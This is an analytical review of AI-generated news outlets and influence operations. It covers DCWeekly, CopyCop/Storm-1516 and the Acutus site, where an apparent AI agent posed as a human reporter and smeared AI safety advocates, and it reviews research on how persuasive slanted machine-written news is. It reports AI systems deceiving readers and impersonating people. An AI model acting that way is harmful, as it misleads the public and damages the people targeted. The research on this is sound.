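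The result fits an earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, and has the advantage of using articles that a real operation published. The two kinds of article could still differ modestly in persuasiveness, because a sample of this size might be too small to show it. The model was also rewriting stories that people had reported, keeping their facts and quotations. An agent that has to find and report its own story has a harder task.

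DCWeekly's greatest success probably owed little to the model's writing. The site helped to spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media posts repeated it, and so did members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe these stories as carefully crafted and say the rest of the site's content was likely there to make it look like a real news outlet. If they are right, most of the 94 articles a day could serve their purpose unread, by being there when someone followed a link to the yacht story and looked around the site.

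### The networks that followed

The operators continued after the BBC exposed them. Researchers track the later sites under the names CopyCop and Storm-1516. Some use the names interchangeably, while others use CopyCop for the network of sites and Storm-1516 for the wider operation. Recorded Future, a company that monitors security threats, found that CopyCop registered 120 websites in three days in May 2024 and had created more than 1,000 author profiles. As of early June, the new AI-generated articles had received little or no amplification on social media.

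The network kept growing, and Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts at least 300 sites set up in 2025 by September. The company identified 35 aimed at the United States. Only six of these had carried the operation's own invented stories or appeared on social media, and the other 29 were republishing rewritten news. Recorded Future still rates the network's impact as significant, because the invented stories regularly attract high engagement once influencers share them. As at DCWeekly, a few stories seem to account for most of the impact.

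One owner can evidently run hundreds of outlets, but they may not differ in voice. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard et al., 2026) compared 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites with 2,385 articles by French journalists. On 50 of the sites, it found text from the model that had been left in by mistake. One article ended with the model's report on how it had followed a ten-point editorial brief. The brief's instructions were to condemn President Macron and Zelensky, write positively about Putin, leave out any mention of other media, and focus on France's economic problems if the original story raised them. The story did not raise them, according to the model's report, but the model added some criticism of the economy anyway.

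This shows that, at least in that article, the slant came mainly from the operators' instructions rather than the model's own bias. Icard and colleagues found 115 cases of the model leaving such comments, and they conclude that the operators systematically gave it the same instructions.

The articles were mediocre imitations of journalism. Quotations made up about 11% of their sentences, compared with 32% in the French press. Nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the journalists' work. One article blamed Macron's government for deepening an economic crisis by neglecting the theft of expensive bicycles. Someone who read several of these sites might well notice that the articles resembled each other, but Icard and colleagues studied only the texts, so it is unknown whether any readers did.

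The operation was still active in 2026, and one of its targets resembles the town example. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* describes three fakes, all impersonations, published between 24 June and 13 July about an AI data center due to open in the town of Hrazdan. They falsely claimed an imminent earthquake risk, cast doubt on the project's finances and infrastructure, and presented the center as a legitimate target for Iran's military. Their reach grew substantially over the three weeks.

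A campaign can reach people without persuading them, and CheckFirst (2026) gave a less alarming verdict on the Armenian campaign. It counted 56 false news sites aimed at Armenians and titled its report *Noise without Effect*. In September, DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) described an attempt to undermine international trust in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves. According to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), the operation also spread false claims about three candidates before the US midterm elections. YAC News is a small outlet, so its report needs more caution than the others.

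There is good evidence of state backing, though some details are uncertain. Recorded Future considers it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, operates the sites with support from Russian military intelligence and the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) notes that the French agency VIGINUM corroborated links to a suspected military intelligence officer but could not confirm that the officer was directly involved. Bernhard's *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (2026) reported in November that a hack of Dougan's systems had revealed who financed him and how extensively he worked for Russia.

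### The Wire by Acutus

Private buyers were paying for influence in the form of news before AI agents existed. Columbia Journalism Review traced $14 million that nonprofits and political action committees spent in 2021 and 2022 on Metric Media, a network of nearly 1,300 websites. *Inside Restoration News, a Political Nonprofit's 'Newsroom'* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes a news site directly funded by a right-wing nonprofit that brought in more than $75 million in 2024. Unlike others of its kind, the site does not use AI or automation to produce its stories. The Wire by Acutus appears to be an attempt at something similar with hardly any staff.

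In April 2026 a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy advocacy group Encode, asking for comments for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. The questions were loaded, the email already contained the article's full title, and Chen offered only a written exchange. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston, who investigated Chen's site for the publication Model Republic.

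Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes Acutus, a site that launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months without naming an editor, a reporter or an owner. It called itself "independent reporting" with contributions from experts. The code for its internal editing page, which anyone could view, included a button for generating a draft, a box for background information that the AI should use, and references to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent". An AI detector classed 69% of the articles as entirely machine-written, another 28% as partly so, and only three articles as written by humans.

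The site also exposed its editing records. Software checked each article for things such as style, quotations and sources, and someone then resolved the problems it flagged. The median time between resolving the first problem and the last was 44 seconds, and publication followed a median of 10 seconds later. The software rated 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision overall, but Acutus published them anyway.

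The 44 seconds may understate how long people spent on an article, because someone could have read it before resolving the first problem. Even so, this does not look like a serious review. Acutus nominally had a human approve what its AI system drafted, but in practice the process was close to automatic publication, with a person choosing the topics and pressing the button.

The evidence that Chen was an AI agent is strong but indirect. Johnston found no trace of such a reporter, the detector classed the email as machine-written, and the code describes software that does this job. At least one expert, the Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, was taken in. He wrote that he had been glad to share his thoughts with a publication run by "a number of independent journalists". Chen also contacted the campaign group PauseAI for an article on what the email called "escalating anti-AI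 radicalism", according to the group's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

By Johnston's count, more than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy for drug companies, cryptocurrency, the data center industry and several Republican Senate campaigns. About 15% concerned AI, and these tended to attack regulation and its supporters. For an article about John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, Acutus asked the clients of his video production firm whether they would keep working with him. Such questions can do harm even if the outlet has few readers, because they put pressure on the person's clients.

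The evidence about ownership is weaker. Johnston found just four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, the president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written one and shared another. Several articles matched the interests of Novus's clients, and one quoted Hynes. Johnston infers from this that Novus probably ran the site.

A longer chain of connections links Acutus to the AI industry. Novus lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. Zac Moffatt of Targeted Victory co-founded Leading the Future, a $125 million super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Its main funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. These connections are documented, but they do not show that money or instructions passed from one end of the chain to the other. Johnston's headline states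 that the super PAC "appears to be funding" Acutus, but in the text Johnston writes only that it may be using the site. Landymore calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*.

Leading the Future denied using Acutus. In a statement quoted in the newsletter Obsolete, the super PAC said that it had not known of the platform before the article appeared, that an outside vendor had apparently used it without the group's knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's contract. This fills a gap in Johnston's case, because the super PAC conceded that a company working for it had probably used Acutus. The statement does not settle whether anyone at Leading the Future asked for the articles or knew about them.

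OpenAI stated in June that it does not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations, and that Brockman and his wife support it in a personal capacity. But a month earlier, the head of Build American AI, the super PAC's nonprofit arm, told a reporter that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI and the super PAC both deny his claim. Even if it is true, it would not show that OpenAI knew about Acutus.

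Johnston is not neutral, since he heads The Midas Project, the nonprofit behind Model Republic. The Midas Project calls itself a watchdog, campaigns on how companies develop AI, and refuses donations from the companies it monitors. Johnston also writes that the same political network had targeted him through an anonymous account. Anyone could check his findings about the code because the site was public, but accepting his conclusions about who was behind it requires some trust in his judgment.

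Acutus failed as an attempt at mass persuasion. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the site received almost no traffic and had published nothing new since the investigation. DCWeekly published about as many articles in an average day as Acutus did in total. But human readers may not have been the only intended audience. Acutus offered its articles free to other publishers, and its settings allowed access by programs that gather text for AI models. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which also has few human visitors, exists mainly to supply text to such programs.

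### A simulated campaign

Operators rarely reveal what their campaigns achieved, so some researchers have tried to build a campaign they can observe from start to finish. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated a social media platform with up to 100,000 AI agents. Most of the agents play ordinary users, and a smaller group plays the operators of an influence campaign. Three members of the research team also worked on the article about AI swarms.

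Each simulation runs twice, once with the operators and once without. When a simulated user encounters a post, a language model judges how the post bears on some attitude, such as support for a policy. A rule the researchers set beforehand then determines whether and how much the user's attitude changes. The campaign's measured influence is how much further users' attitudes move toward its goal in the run with the operators.

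This is weak evidence about people because the researchers chose how easily the simulated users change their minds. If they halved the effect of each post on attitudes, the campaign would look much less effective, even though nobody had learned anything new about real readers. Other research has found that simulated readers overstate the effects of messages. Olejnik and colleagues state that their measure "does not estimate real-world persuasion". They offer the system as a way to trace how a campaign spreads and to test assumptions about it, which seems a reasonable use.

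### Which premises are disputed

Few people dispute that AI makes articles cheaper to produce, but they disagree about how much that matters, since writing may never have been the main obstacle. DCWeekly already filled its pages for almost nothing by copying other people's work.

There is fairly good evidence that machine-written news persuades people about as well as human-written news when they have just read a single article in a survey. It is much less certain whether either kind changes many minds in ordinary life, and if both effects are close to zero, it matters little that they are equal.

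CopyCop showed that one owner can run many outlets. It is still disputed whether readers encounter enough of them to mistake repetition for agreement. A resident who sees only one of the company's five sites gets no added false confidence from the other four.

The credibility of the news format is more contested. Fuller trusted Acutus enough to answer its questions, but Calvin was immediately suspicious. An unfamiliar site has no reputation to draw on, and a label stating that AI wrote the articles might reduce the trust the format provides. Plagiarism Today argues that AI-generated images and videos on social media are more effective, and that established publications printing dubious AI text are a bigger threat than fake outlets. Schroeder and colleagues treat the harms they describe as conditional and think growing skepticism toward unverified content could limit some of them.

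The argument also assumes that people will see the articles, though its supporters often don't say so. Acutus and most of CopyCop's American sites apparently had almost no audience. The yacht story reached a large audience because politicians and social media users shared it, so counting an outlet's own visitors can badly underestimate how many people see one of its stories.

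## The case that their influence will stay small

A skeptic can accept that a language model writes persuasive news for a few dollars and still expect AI-run outlets to change very little. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon thinks that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder. *Don’t Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues at greater length that people overestimate what generative AI does to elections.

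The full argument that AI-run outlets will not persuade people on a mass scale has five premises. Attention is scarce, so publishing more articles does not create more readers. People choose outlets they already agree with, and their opinions on familiar issues are stable. Rival messages cancel out, and propagandists never lacked text. Simon and Altay had national elections in mind, and some of these premises look weaker in a local dispute such as the vote on the data center.

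### The competition for attention

Simon and Altay regard attention as the main bottleneck. An article has no effect until someone sees it, and it competes with entertainment as well as other news. Most people get their political news from a few sources. RuntimeWire publishes about 21 stories a day and could perhaps publish 200, but its readers would have no more time to read them.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how much it costs to get people to talk with a chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta inviting people to do so. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which only about 5 cents went to running the language model. They then ran a second advertisement that offered people $1 to take part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, fewer than 1%. At that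 rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations. Chen and colleagues assumed that every 100 conversations would win five votes, which gives 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of those adults.

Campaigns also had trouble getting voters to engage with AI in the 2026 US midterms. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted.

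Reading an article takes less effort than talking to a chatbot, so an outlet may get a better response. But an article is also less persuasive. Simon cites a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK in which conversations with language models moved opinions 41% to 52% more than single, static messages did.

Researchers who rate AI's persuasive abilities highly accept much of this argument. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but acknowledges that this ability does not guarantee an audience. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) gives more weight to the small effects seen outside experiments and ranks AI somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional persuader.

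Linch also describes an exception. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them, and the accounts seem to have done better than about 98% of human users. But people on that forum have already agreed to listen, and a new outlet cannot count on readers who have done the same.

### The reach calculation

An outlet's effect on national opinion is the share of adults it reaches multiplied by the average change among them. Suppose a site reaches 0.5% of a country's 200 million adults and shifts opinion among them by 2 percentage points. It has a million readers and changes 20,000 minds, which moves national opinion by 0.005 × 2, or 0.01 points. A million readers would be a very large audience for an outlet run by one person, and Acutus had almost none. An experiment would need about 380 million people in each group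 to detect a shift of 0.01 points, which is more than the country's 200 million adults.

Two points may also be too high if the figure comes from a survey experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would remain in real life, using unskippable YouTube advertisements as the example. The median guess was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. At 14%, the site would move its readers by 0.28 points and change 2,800 minds. This is expert opinion about advertisements and could be wrong for news, but few people would expect the real effect to be larger than the survey effect.

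The guesses also affect the estimated cost of AI persuasion. Simon cites Chen and colleagues' estimate that winning a vote costs about $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning. They assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in a survey, but that ordinary advertisements would keep only 1% of their survey effect. If advertisements keep 14%, their cost per vote falls from $100 to about $7. The data center company might then do better to buy advertisements than to build an outlet and pay to attract readers.

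The result of the reach calculation depends heavily on who the readers are and how the stories get to them. Each case below holds the effect on readers at 2 points.

| Case | Share reached | Shift in opinion | Minds changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 200 million adults | 0.5% | 0.01 points | 20,000 |
| 100 such sites with the same readers | 0.5% | 0.01 points | 20,000 |
| 100 such sites whose readers overlap at random | 39% | 0.79 points | about 1.6 million |
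| 100 such sites with entirely separate readers | 50% | 1 point | 2 million |
| A dominant platform shows one site's stories to half of all adults | 50% | 1 point | 2 million |
| One site with 2,000 readers, all in a town of 10,000 voters | 20% | 0.4 points in the town | 40 |

Owning many sites helps only if they attract different people. The Internet Research Agency's posts mostly reached the same small group of users, which is closer to the second row of the table than to the fourth. Most of CopyCop's American sites had little visible audience.

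Even the shift in the first row could decide a very close election. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so a shift of 0.01 points can reverse a result only if the margin is below 0.02 points, or fewer than 1,000 votes in an electorate of 5 million voters. Such results are rare in large elections, and an owner could not know in advance where one would occur. In the town, the 40 converts could reverse a margin of up to 79 votes, and the owner would know which contest to target.

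The platform case is the hardest to dismiss, because past limits on reach may not hold once other machines distribute the news. Simon and Altay report that 7% of people in an international survey got news from generative AI in 2025. If one outlet's slant affected every answer those people read and moved them by 2 points, national opinion would shift by 0.14 points, 14 times the starting figure. No outlet is likely to have that much influence over chatbots. But the largest possible shift grows as more people use them, and Chen and colleagues expect the risk from AI persuasion to grow for this reason.

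### Readers who already agree

Simon and Altay argue that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. They cite research showing that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low overall and concentrated in a small group who look for it. By the same logic, residents who already oppose the data center would be the first to find a site that attacks it, and the site would reach few supporters whose minds it could change.

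This premise also weakens the argument that repetition across many sites persuades people. In one study that Simon and Altay cite, repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. In another, repetition had no effect when people distrusted the source. Five sites could all claim that electricity bills will not rise without convincing a resident who trusts none of them.

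Yet an outlet that reaches only its own side may still get those readers to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which talking with an AI system raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed mostly among people who did not. The researchers paid participants, so a news site would probably have a much smaller effect. But even without changing anyone's opinion, coverage that brought an extra 2% of 2,000 sympathetic residents to the polls would add 40 votes.

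People also come across news they did not choose. Simon and Altay themselves argue that chatbots will not seal people into echo chambers, because incidental exposure to other views is common both online and offline. Slanted stories can reach people the same way, so selective exposure probably limits an outlet's regular readership more than it limits the spread of a single story.

### Stable opinions and rival messages

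The best evidence that political opinions are hard to move comes from election campaigns, which spend far more on persuasion than any AI-run outlet does. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. The experiments showed effects in only two rare situations. One was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. The other was when a campaign contacted voters long before election day and measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded.

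Simon and Altay also cite an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. The result they quote concerns turnout, so it is weaker evidence about opinions. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on political knowledge, views of the candidates or turnout. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views shifted those views by just 0.034 SD.

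These findings may be a poor guide to the data center vote. In a general election, most voters know from party labels whom they prefer, and both sides have usually been campaigning for months. Few residents will have a settled view of a building that a company proposed last spring. Simon and Altay allow that AI-generated content could have a stronger impact in "data voids", subjects on which little information circulates. Local issues in a town that has lost its newspaper may well qualify.

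Even a stable electorate contains some people who might change their minds. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the canvassing organization Working America used early field experiments to find them. In one state, using those experiments to choose whom to visit gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition. A small outlet would struggle to copy this method, because an audience of 2,000 is too small to show a 2-point effect reliably. But a sponsor with a large advertising budget could run the experiments elsewhere and give the outlet the results.

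Simon and Altay also took some comfort from early signs that language models persuade best when the evidence is on their side, but later work has made this less reassuring. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and truth had no consistent advantage. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, but an owner who wants to mislead readers has no reason to give that instruction.

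An owner may not need falsehoods to influence readers. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are generally good at telling true news from false. That skill offers little protection against articles that are accurate but slanted.

Effective messages can also cancel each other out. If the company's site wins 40 votes for the data center and its opponents' site wins 40 against, the result is the same as if neither site existed. Cheap AI could make this more common by letting both sides afford an outlet.

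But rivals cancel each other out only when they are about equally strong, and often they are not. According to Tadepalli, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and Republicans spent about 90% of it. Polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, which Tadepalli takes as a sign that the advertisements failed. But a polling error that large could easily hide a one-point gain for the Republicans. In the town, the company may be the only side that can pay for an outlet. And where both sides have one, their effects on the issue's prominence add up instead of canceling out.

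### Cheap text

Simon and Altay point out that making up a false story has always been easy. Propagandists can take a picture out of context or simply lie, and these methods still account for most of the misinformation researchers find. In a study of WhatsApp during India's 2024 election, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral messages contained AI-generated content. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's elections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly puts AI's share of content flagged as misleading on social media at around 1%. It finds limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or effective compared with human-made content.

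These percentages are better evidence about fake pictures and videos than about news sites. Machine-written text is often hard to recognize, and fact-checkers have no reason to flag an article that is slanted but accurate. The election figures also date from 2024, before most of today's AI-run outlets existed. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects on elections but not subtle ones.

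Cheap text may matter most where hiring writers was never worth the money. Governments could always pay for propaganda about a presidential election. A company interested in one town's vote would rarely have paid for a staffed newspaper there, but it might pay $18,000 for software. The premise that text was never scarce is therefore more convincing for national propaganda than for local disputes.

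### Where the two cases part

Both sides can accept that most AI-run outlets have few readers. They differ over how much slant in a single article sways its readers, and whether small effects build up over weeks of reading or fade between visits. They also differ over how often a story reaches people who never visit the site, as the yacht story did through politicians and social media. It is also unclear whether readers will accept news from an outlet once they know a machine wrote it.

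## Whether slant in a machine-written article changes readers' views

A slanted article may change whether readers believe its main claim, what they think about a related issue, or which government policies they support. In studies where people read one or a few texts, the effects were large on belief in the claim, small on related opinions and almost zero on policy preferences. But no experiment measured all three outcomes while also giving people opposite slants on the same facts, so differences between the studies may explain some of this pattern.

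### Agreement with an article's own claim

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, reports an early test of machine-written propaganda, run in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers took six short articles from covert propaganda campaigns that originated in Russia or Iran. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating each article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles on each topic.

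In the study, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the topics and rated how much they agreed with the main claims. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US-Mexico border. As a baseline, participants also rated claims on the other four topics without reading anything about them.

| What participants had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
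|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| A GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| A GPT-3 article, leaving out two that failed to make the claim | 45.6% |
| A GPT-3 article written from a prompt in better English | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from a prompt in better English | 52.7% |

The 19.1-point rise from an ordinary GPT-3 article amounts to a persuasion rate of about 25%, compared with about 30% for the original propaganda. The last row probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve, because the researchers used the participants' answers to identify the best articles. Some of those articles may have scored highest by luck, and a propagandist would have to choose before seeing any answers.

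Few Americans would have known whether Saudi Arabia had made such a commitment, and they had a reason to say yes after reading an article that said it had. The survey did not measure whether the article changed their views on the wall or on American policy in the Middle East. The test of DCWeekly's articles had the same limitation.

### Opinions on related issues

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two little-known events: the Seattle general strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. The summaries came either from Wikipedia or from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and all were factually accurate.

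GPT-4o wrote three versions. For the default version, the researchers told it only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions drawn from survey data. Participants then answered questions about present-day issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

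| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal frame | 3.67 | 0.28 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative frame | 3.36 | 0.13 SD more conservative |

The liberal frame shifted the views of liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative frame had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives. Resistance to disliked frames would not explain why conservatives accepted the liberal one. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own leanings and produced weaker text. If so, the asymmetry comes from GPT-4o and could disappear or reverse with another model.

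The default result matters most for an AI-run outlet because it suggests that an owner who gives no political instructions could still shift readers' opinions. It is also the least certain of the three results. If the four groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.27 SD. The researchers found no effect of the default summaries among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analysed each separately, and a further analysis gave moderate support for the absence of an effect. The comparison also depends on Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own.

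GPT-4o leaned the same way when it summarized a wide range of similar events, but this may not hold for news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that AI summaries usually contain less political bias than the articles they summarize. However, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, tested 27 models and found that their news summaries often contained more framing than summaries written by people. Both findings can be true, because a summary can be framed without favoring a party, for example by playing up the health risks of a new drug.

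### Knowledge without persuasion

Anand and colleagues also asked readers what they wanted the government to do. They worked with Focus Online, a German news site that reaches about 45% of the country's adult internet users each month. Visitors who agreed to take part in an unspecified experiment saw what looked like the normal homepage but was a copy the researchers controlled.

A quarter of participants saw a true story in the top news position, and another quarter saw a false version there. For the other half, the true or false story appeared as sponsored content from TruthExpress.de, a site the researchers had invented, and a bread recipe took the news position. As soon as a participant clicked or scrolled, the page closed and three questions appeared. One tested knowledge of the fact in the story, one was about an attitude, and one was about a policy.

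| Topic | Participants | True and false versions | Attitude question | Policy question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, December 2022 | 3,251 | Crime fell 4.9%, or rose 24% | Do you feel safe walking alone near home after dark? | Allow facial recognition in public places? |
| Economy, July 2023 | 4,296 | Unemployment fell 7%, or rose 7% | Is the German economy strong? | Offer more job training? |
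| Environment, August 2023 | 3,738 | Renewable power rose 8.5%, or fell 8.5% | Must Germans do more to fight climate change? | Give tax credits for renewable energy? |
| Gender equity, October 2023 | 3,947 | The pay gap has shrunk since 2006, or grown | Are men and women treated equally at work? | Require a quota of women on company boards? |

The stories had a large effect on knowledge. Among people who saw the true crime story in the news position, 68.5% said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. The effects on attitudes and policy preferences were close to zero on all four topics.

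Sponsored content also had no effect on attitudes and preferences, but it produced a 23.7-point gap in knowledge about crime. TruthExpress.de, a source nobody had heard of, therefore had about 70% of the editors' effect. This is a warning about unknown AI-run outlets, although TruthExpress.de had the advantage of appearing on a well-known site's homepage. Everyone saw a story on the topic, so it is unclear how much the true version informed people and how much the false one misled them.

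Anand and colleagues showed that changing a fact did not change people's policy preferences within a few minutes, but this is not evidence that slant doesn't work. Their experiments compared true news with false news, and both versions were short, dry and free of argument. They did not test whether a slanted outlet could change readers' views by surrounding the correct crime figure with interviews with frightened residents, or by running a crime story every day.

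Some of the comparisons were mild even as a test of facts. Both versions of the pay story stated that women earned 18% less than men, so a reader who wanted quotas because of that gap had the same reason to want them either way. Both versions of the unemployment story gave a total of about 2.4 million. Readers could also draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. A fall in renewable power might convince one person that tax credits are necessary and another that they waste money, and an average across readers would hide both changes.

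The experiments could also have missed small effects. The researchers reduced each answer to one of two categories, so a reader who went from feeling "rather unsafe" to "very unsafe" counted as unchanged. With roughly 800 to 1,100 people in each condition, a single experiment cannot rule out a shift of 4 or 5 percentage points. Pooling all four experiments would reduce the margin of error to about 2 points, still as large as the shift in the data center example.

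### Rewriting the same story

A language model can change a story's wording or emphasis while keeping its facts, which allows a more direct test of slant. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, used one to make liberal news more acceptable to conservatives. They took ten opinion headlines and their short descriptions from MSNBC, a liberal American broadcaster, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite them in two ways. Participants saw a random mix of original and rewritten versions.

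In the first experiment, the model only replaced emotive words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". The 176 conservative participants did not find the new versions less biased, more trustworthy or more complete, and they were no more open to considering the writer's perspective. Their trust rose by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero.

In the second experiment, the model could restructure sentences to suit a conservative style of communication. The headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination". This time trust rose by 0.37 points among 176 conservatives and by 0.16 points among 172 liberals, so toning down the slant did not reduce trust among readers on the outlet's own side.

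The deeper rewriting may have changed more than the frame. The original headline asserts that the policy permits discrimination, while the new one reports that some people think so. A separate group compared the original and rewritten versions and judged that a factual claim had changed 38% of the time, compared with 24% for the word swaps. Some of the gain in trust could therefore come from different content, a problem Scheufele and Tewksbury see in many framing studies. The participants rated only headlines and descriptions, and Feroz and Kunst did not ask them whether their views on civil rights had changed.

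Readers may not notice when an article leaves out the other side. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, had language models rewrite an article about whether local officials could still count on FEMA, the US disaster agency. The four versions were either neutral or highly emotional, and either balanced or one-sided. Participants rated the arguments in all four as about equally imbalanced, at 5.27 to 5.53 out of 7, compared with 5.33 for the original. Emotional language had more effect on how they felt, with average disgust rising from 2.62 to as much as 3.36 on a five-point scale.

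This experiment is weak evidence that one-sidedness goes unnoticed. Only 45 people read each version, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. Participants also rated the same articles as both fairly trustworthy and fairly biased, which may mean some were not reading closely. Khatiwada and colleagues did not measure opinions about FEMA.

A headline can also change who reads a story. In *Using Generative AI to Increase Skeptics' Engagement with Climate Science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) used the open model Llama 3 to rewrite climate headlines so they would not clash with the beliefs of people who deny climate change. For example, "Inside the Giant 'Sky Rivers' Swelling with Climate Change" became "Chasing the Storm: Scientists Fly into Atmospheric Rivers to Improve Forecasts". About 2,000 Americans then used a simulated social media feed with either the original or the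 rewritten headlines.

Climate skeptics upvoted the rewritten headlines about 11 percentage points more often. They also bookmarked them more often, but that difference was not statistically significant among skeptics alone. Each participant then read one of the climate articles they had bookmarked. On average, participants' beliefs moved toward the scientific consensus by 0.8 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between the two kinds of headline. Participants may have changed their answers partly to please the researchers, who showed them their earlier answers and invited them to revise them.

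The headlines therefore had a much clearer effect on what skeptics were willing to promote than on what they believed. That could be useful to an outlet that struggles to reach people outside its own side.

Llama 3 had rated all of its headlines as not misleading, but a professional fact-checker rejected 19 of the 47 that reached that stage as insufficiently accurate or relevant. Although Bago and colleagues deliberately set a strict standard, an outlet that relies on a model to check its own headlines would have published all 19.

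### Simulated readers

An owner could try to find the most persuasive version of a story by asking a language model to play the part of the readers. Researchers do something similar with "silicon participants", models instructed to answer a survey as a person with given traits, such as age, gender and politics. This is far cheaper than recruiting people, and some results are encouraging. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 survey experiments. The model's estimates of 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones.

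Feroz and Kunst got much worse results when they repeated their own experiments with simulated participants, each matched to a real participant's demographic details and survey answers. The word swaps had no detectable effect on real conservatives, but all six models predicted significant improvements on every measure. For example, o3-mini predicted a 0.27-point rise in trust, compared with 0.05 among real conservatives.

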